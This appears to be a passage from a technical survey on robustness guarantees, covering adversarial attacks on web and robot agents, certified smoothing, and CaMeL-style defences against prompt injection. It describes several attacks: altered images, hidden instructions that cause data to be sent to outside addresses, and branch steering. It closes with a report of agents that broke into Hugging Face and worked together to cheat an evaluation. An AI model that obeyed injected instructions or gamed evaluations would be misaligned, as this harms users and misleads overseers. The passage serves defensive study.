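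The bounds apply to the learned model, and the real system may move differently. In the paper, two standard ways of estimating the posterior gave the learned policy average bounds of 0.21 and 0.40 for the same obstacle layout. The higher bound came from variational inference, which is known to underestimate uncertainty. An overconfident model can therefore produce a higher bound even when the puck is no safer.

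The calculation also draws new weights at every step, as if the laws of motion changed at random during a run. A real puck's friction is fixed. If the model underestimates it, the error points the same way at every step and can build up, whereas errors from redrawn weights partly cancel out.

### Crowds, causes and trust

Kwiatkowska describes a planner by Sheng and colleagues for robots moving through crowds. It uses recorded data to predict where pedestrians will go, since treating them all as opponents would leave the robot little room to move. Adaptive conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction, and a shield, which filters the robot's actions, blocks moves that would enter these margins. The designers can choose any probability threshold for the safety guarantee. Kwiatkowska reports that the planner outperformed the state of the art on real pedestrian data.

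Adaptive conformal prediction, unlike the ordinary version, widens its margins after misses and narrows them after successes. This keeps the long-run share of misses near a chosen rate even when behaviour changes, but several misses can still occur in a row when a crowd suddenly behaves differently.

FUN2MODEL also worked on the complaint that neural networks learn only associations. Kwiatkowska gives the example of an airline's past ticket sales. A popular conference raises both prices and sales, so the records may suggest that higher prices attract customers. Fuel costs help to isolate the effect of price on sales, because they influence demand only through the price. Shao and colleagues developed a learning method that uses such variables, known as instruments. They proved that under mild conditions its estimates converge to the true effect of an action, and derived a guarantee for the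 resulting decisions. These results depend on a valid instrument, and data alone cannot fully confirm that a variable is one.

The project's aims included models of people's goals, beliefs and trust. According to its progress report on CORDIS for October 2022 to March 2024, researchers built a game model of human reasoning and used it to control a bot. People then played a trust game against the bot, which gave new insight into social trust. Other work added trust to a robot's motion planning, or planned for people and robots that sometimes take the wrong action by mistake.

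The crossing game includes none of this, and its pedestrian has no destination and no reason to trust or distrust the car. The same report lists integrating cognition into game models as future work. In her May 2025 talk, after the project's planned five years, Kwiatkowska still named supporting interaction with human decision makers as a major challenge, along with scaling to complex networks and properties.

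## Agents built on vision-language models

The networks in the parking and crossing games turn a few coordinates into one of a few percepts. A vision-language model takes an image and text and generates more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers can connect such a model to a browser, so that it receives a screenshot, outputs a command such as "click at (412, 230)", and receives a new screenshot after the click. A vision-language-action model controls a robot in the same way, with camera images as input and movements as output. These agents can work on web pages and in rooms that nobody has modelled in advance, so nobody can supply the camera function h or the movement rule g that a proof of "never collide" requires.

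### Altered images on web pages

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) designed 200 attacks on agents that use a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum in a test environment. In each attack, the agent works for an honest user while another user, the attacker, tries to cause a particular wrong result, such as adding the attacker's product to the cart or reporting a false colour. The attacker can change one of their own images by at most 16/256 per pixel value. That is about eight times the 2/255 used for CIFAR-10, but the image fills less than 5% of the page.

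| Agent | Model whose weights the attacker has | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with a separate captioning model | the captioning model | 67% |
| GPT-4o with a separate captioning model | the captioning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own captions | none in the agent | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions | none in the agent | 10% |

The captioning model describes each image in words for the agent. In the tests with GPT-4o, the captioning model wrote what the attacker wanted for 92% of the altered images, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks. In the last two rows, the attacker tuned the image against other, public models and relied on the effect carrying over to the model under attack.

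Wu and colleagues also added a model that checks the agent's work and can trigger a second attempt. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when this checker received a clean description of the image. When the attack also reached the checker, the rate rose to 36%, so the agent was less robust with the checker than without it.

These rates don't show how often an agent would meet such an image. An agent had already completed each of the 200 tasks without an attack, and each run starts on the page with the altered content. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are also old models. Newer studies show that agents are still vulnerable, but the rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested attacks on web pages whose content keeps changing. Two earlier attacks succeeded only 5.26% and 6.81% of the time on one open agent.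 The paper's own method did better on every agent and website, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak.

*MissClick* (2026) gives examples in which changes of up to 16/255 to a screenshot move the model's output coordinates to a place the attacker chose. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds icons to the screenshot, and gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses its target. An added icon changes some pixels completely, so a certificate for small pixel changes would not cover it.

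### Robots

Robots often fail even without an attacker. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which completed 79% to 97% of tasks under normal conditions but only about 40% to 63% when something disturbed the images, the instructions, the objects or the robot's movements. Blocking part of the view did the most damage, cutting success rates to about a third of normal on average. A delay between command and movement cut them by about half, although it does not alter any single image. Normal performance predicted performance under disturbance poorly. One model completed 94% of undisturbed tasks and 58% of disturbed ones, while another completed 95% and 50%.

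In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced performance the most. Changes to the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop, 25.3 percentage points. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes this to models relying less on the instruction than expected and taking cues from the scene. A robot that ignored its instructions entirely would be perfectly stable when they changed, but it would have the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in overly invariant classifiers.

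*RedVLA* (2026) reports on physical attacks against such robots. The attacks succeeded 88.2% of the time on average when the instructions were also disturbed, and 85.5% of the time when the images were. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) explains that small disturbances can ruin a long task because early errors in movement add up until the robot is far off course. It concludes that robustness is a property of the whole task, not of single predictions.

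### What should stay the same

A classifier is locally robust if it gives every input in the perturbation set the same label. Requiring a vision-language agent to produce the same text for every input would be far too strict, since "the door is open" and "the door isn't shut" would count as different outputs. Requiring identical click coordinates would have the same problem, since two clicks on the same button can have different coordinates.

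Plans vary even when the input stays fixed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had models write several plans for the same computer task and measured how much the plans overlapped. The average overlap was 0.044, where 1 means identical. An agent whose plans differ without any perturbation cannot have a useful certificate that its plan will stay the same under perturbation.

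Requiring the same output can also be too lenient. If a banner pushes the page down, a click at (412, 230) may hit "delete" instead of "save". In that case, the agent should output different coordinates. The user wants the click to have the same effect, and stating that requirement takes a description of the page and of what its buttons do.

### Certificates for the model

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certificates apply most naturally to single components such as the image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the model. Certificates still largely don't cover how the model combines those numbers with the text, follows instructions and writes the answer.

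Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify the whole model by changing what counts as a label. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, but if every distinct text is its own class, hardly any two copies vote for the same one. With 32,000 possible tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are more than 10^450 classes. Seferis and colleagues propose three replacements:

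- A second model, the judge, sorts answers into harmful and harmless.
- A robot's output is one of a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop".
- The judge groups answers that mean the same.

The list of commands fits the smoothing theorem directly. With the harmful/harmless label, the certificate covers only that label, so the content of a harmless answer may still change. Grouping by meaning has another problem. The theorem needs a fixed label for every answer, but the procedure compares each new answer with those it has already stored. Suppose the judge matches "turn slightly left" with "turn left", and "turn left" with "turn sharply left", but not "turn slightly left" with "turn sharply left". The vote count then depends on which answer came first.

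The judge also makes mistakes. If it reports the winning class with probability at least q and is wrong with probability ε, Seferis and colleagues calculate the true probability as at least

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For any ε below one half, this is no smaller than q, so they conclude that the radius calculated from q remains valid. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful answers. Suppose it labels every harmless answer correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless. If it labels 90% of all answers as harmless, only 83% are, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.48.

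One test of the method used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with prompts that it should refuse and images that an attacker might alter to make it comply. The average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. It was about half as large with 100 noisy copies per image as with 10,000. On four graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. At that speed, an agent that calls the model 40 times in a task would need about 25 minutes to certify every call with 1,000 copies.

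These radii are too small to cover the attacks on web agents. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies an L2 distance of only 1.6. Changing every value of a 180-by-180-pixel colour image by 16/256 moves it an L2 distance of 19.5.

Smoothing can be applied to models much larger than deterministic verifiers can handle. The judge alone has nine billion parameters, about 65 times as many as VGG16, the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition. Vision-language models are also transformers, and the image transformers in that competition had at most 76,000 parameters.

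Seferis and colleagues certify robustness only to changes in the image. Text has no direct equivalent of normally distributed noise, and they leave the search for a suitable kind of "noisy prompt" to future work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites certificates for narrower changes to text, one against word substitutions and another based on randomly masking words. A guarantee against word substitutions would not cover an attacker who adds a sentence of instructions to a web page.

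Another option is to run many attacks and calculate a statistical limit on the failure rate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data that agents read. GPT-5.5 failed none of them, even without a special defence, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.4% for this collection of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness, because other researchers broke every leading model they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. The calculation also assumes that the 949 cases are independent samples, which they are not, because they combine 97 user tasks with 35 attack goals.

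### Limiting what the agent can do

A different kind of guarantee allows the model to be wrong and limits the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent obeys it. CaMeL separates trusted from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Dana a summary of some meeting notes:

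1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and emails the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the notes to a second, quarantined model, which returns a summary but cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call it checks a security policy, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read them.

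If the notes contain the sentence "forward everything to this outside address", the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a bad summary, and the program has no step that sends anything to another address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the property that CaMeL enforces control-flow integrity. In the form used for local robustness, it is

for every untrusted content u: the sequence of tool calls is one that the program P allows,

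where P depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The statement has no radius ε and holds for a model of any size, because the interpreter enforces it and the proof never looks at the model's weights.

The interpreter also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs are written in a subset of Python, whose features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. For instance, if an error occurs only when a secret number is large, seeing the error reveals that the number is large. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds gaps in how CaMeL tracks information flow and concludes that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for arbitrary programs.

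With the separation, agents also complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent directs several others. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

### CaMeL on a screen

An agent that works from screenshots normally looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planner is not allowed to. Foerster and colleagues therefore have the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice that covers the page. The program calls a quarantined vision model to answer questions about the screen and find the coordinates of buttons. The average program has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in a benchmark where agents use text-based tools.

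They tested this design on OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The table covers tasks that each agent had completed without the separation.

| Agent | Completed without separation | Also completed with it, first attempt | Also completed with it, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 | 39 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 | 62 |

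The last column applies only if somebody can tell which of the five attempts worked. However, the choice of tasks puts the separated version at a disadvantage. On all 339 automatically scored tasks, UI-TARS completed 51 at the first attempt with the separation and 60 without it. For Claude, the loss may be larger than the table shows, because Foerster and colleagues stopped the ordinary agent after 15 steps, and it does much better with 50.

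Control-flow integrity does not prevent the vision model from misreading the screen, which allows an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the program into its branch for cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement even though the planner wrote every action. Using a second model to check the first did not stop an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels.

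In CaMeL's original setting, security policies can block some harmful uses of false data because a command such as "send email" has a clear meaning and a named recipient. A click has no fixed meaning, so a policy for clicks is hard to write. A policy is also hard to write for a robot's command to raise its arm, which is safe or dangerous depending on what is above the arm.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) show in *Secure-CUA* that an attacker does not need a second branch. They asked Foerster and colleagues' system to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, misleading content on the page caused the vision model to return the coordinates of another post's downvote button. The program ran exactly as written, so a check that compared plans would not have detected the attack.

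Secure-CUA covers the untrusted parts of the page, such as reviews and advertisements, before the model looks for a button. It also writes a short new program for each step instead of one for the whole task. If a program needs information from a covered region, it must specify in advance what to ask and how to use the answer. A review can then supply the text that the agent copies into a form, but it cannot affect which field the agent fills in.

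Choudhary and colleagues prove that if these limits hold at each step, they hold for the whole run, even against an attacker who adapts. This guarantee does not weaken with more steps, unlike one that allows a failure probability of 0.001 per decision. In 6,000 runs without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent and 13.17% for the CaMeL version. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the ordinary agent.

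The proof assumes that everything an attacker controls is marked as untrusted. In the tests, this marking depended on rules that people wrote for each website. The proof also assumes that the model finds the right button on the covered page, which is part of the perception problem. A camera image of a kitchen has no markup that a program could use to tell trusted objects from untrusted ones.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the model's answers about untrusted content are correct. Suppose a user asks for a blue kettle, and a seller has altered the photograph of a red one so that the model reports it as blue. The agent then buys the red kettle, which is a permitted action. In some of their attacks, Wu and colleagues had similar goals, such as making the model report a false colour or price.

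Guarantees for single agents can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running under CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third directed both. The directing agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent therefore followed an instruction hidden in the database and sent the applicants' data to an outside address. With instructions and data kept in separate channels between agents, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models.

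All these designs trust the planning model to write a program that serves the user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked together for days to cheat an evaluation. The break-in was a failure of agent conduct, which stability under input changes does not address.
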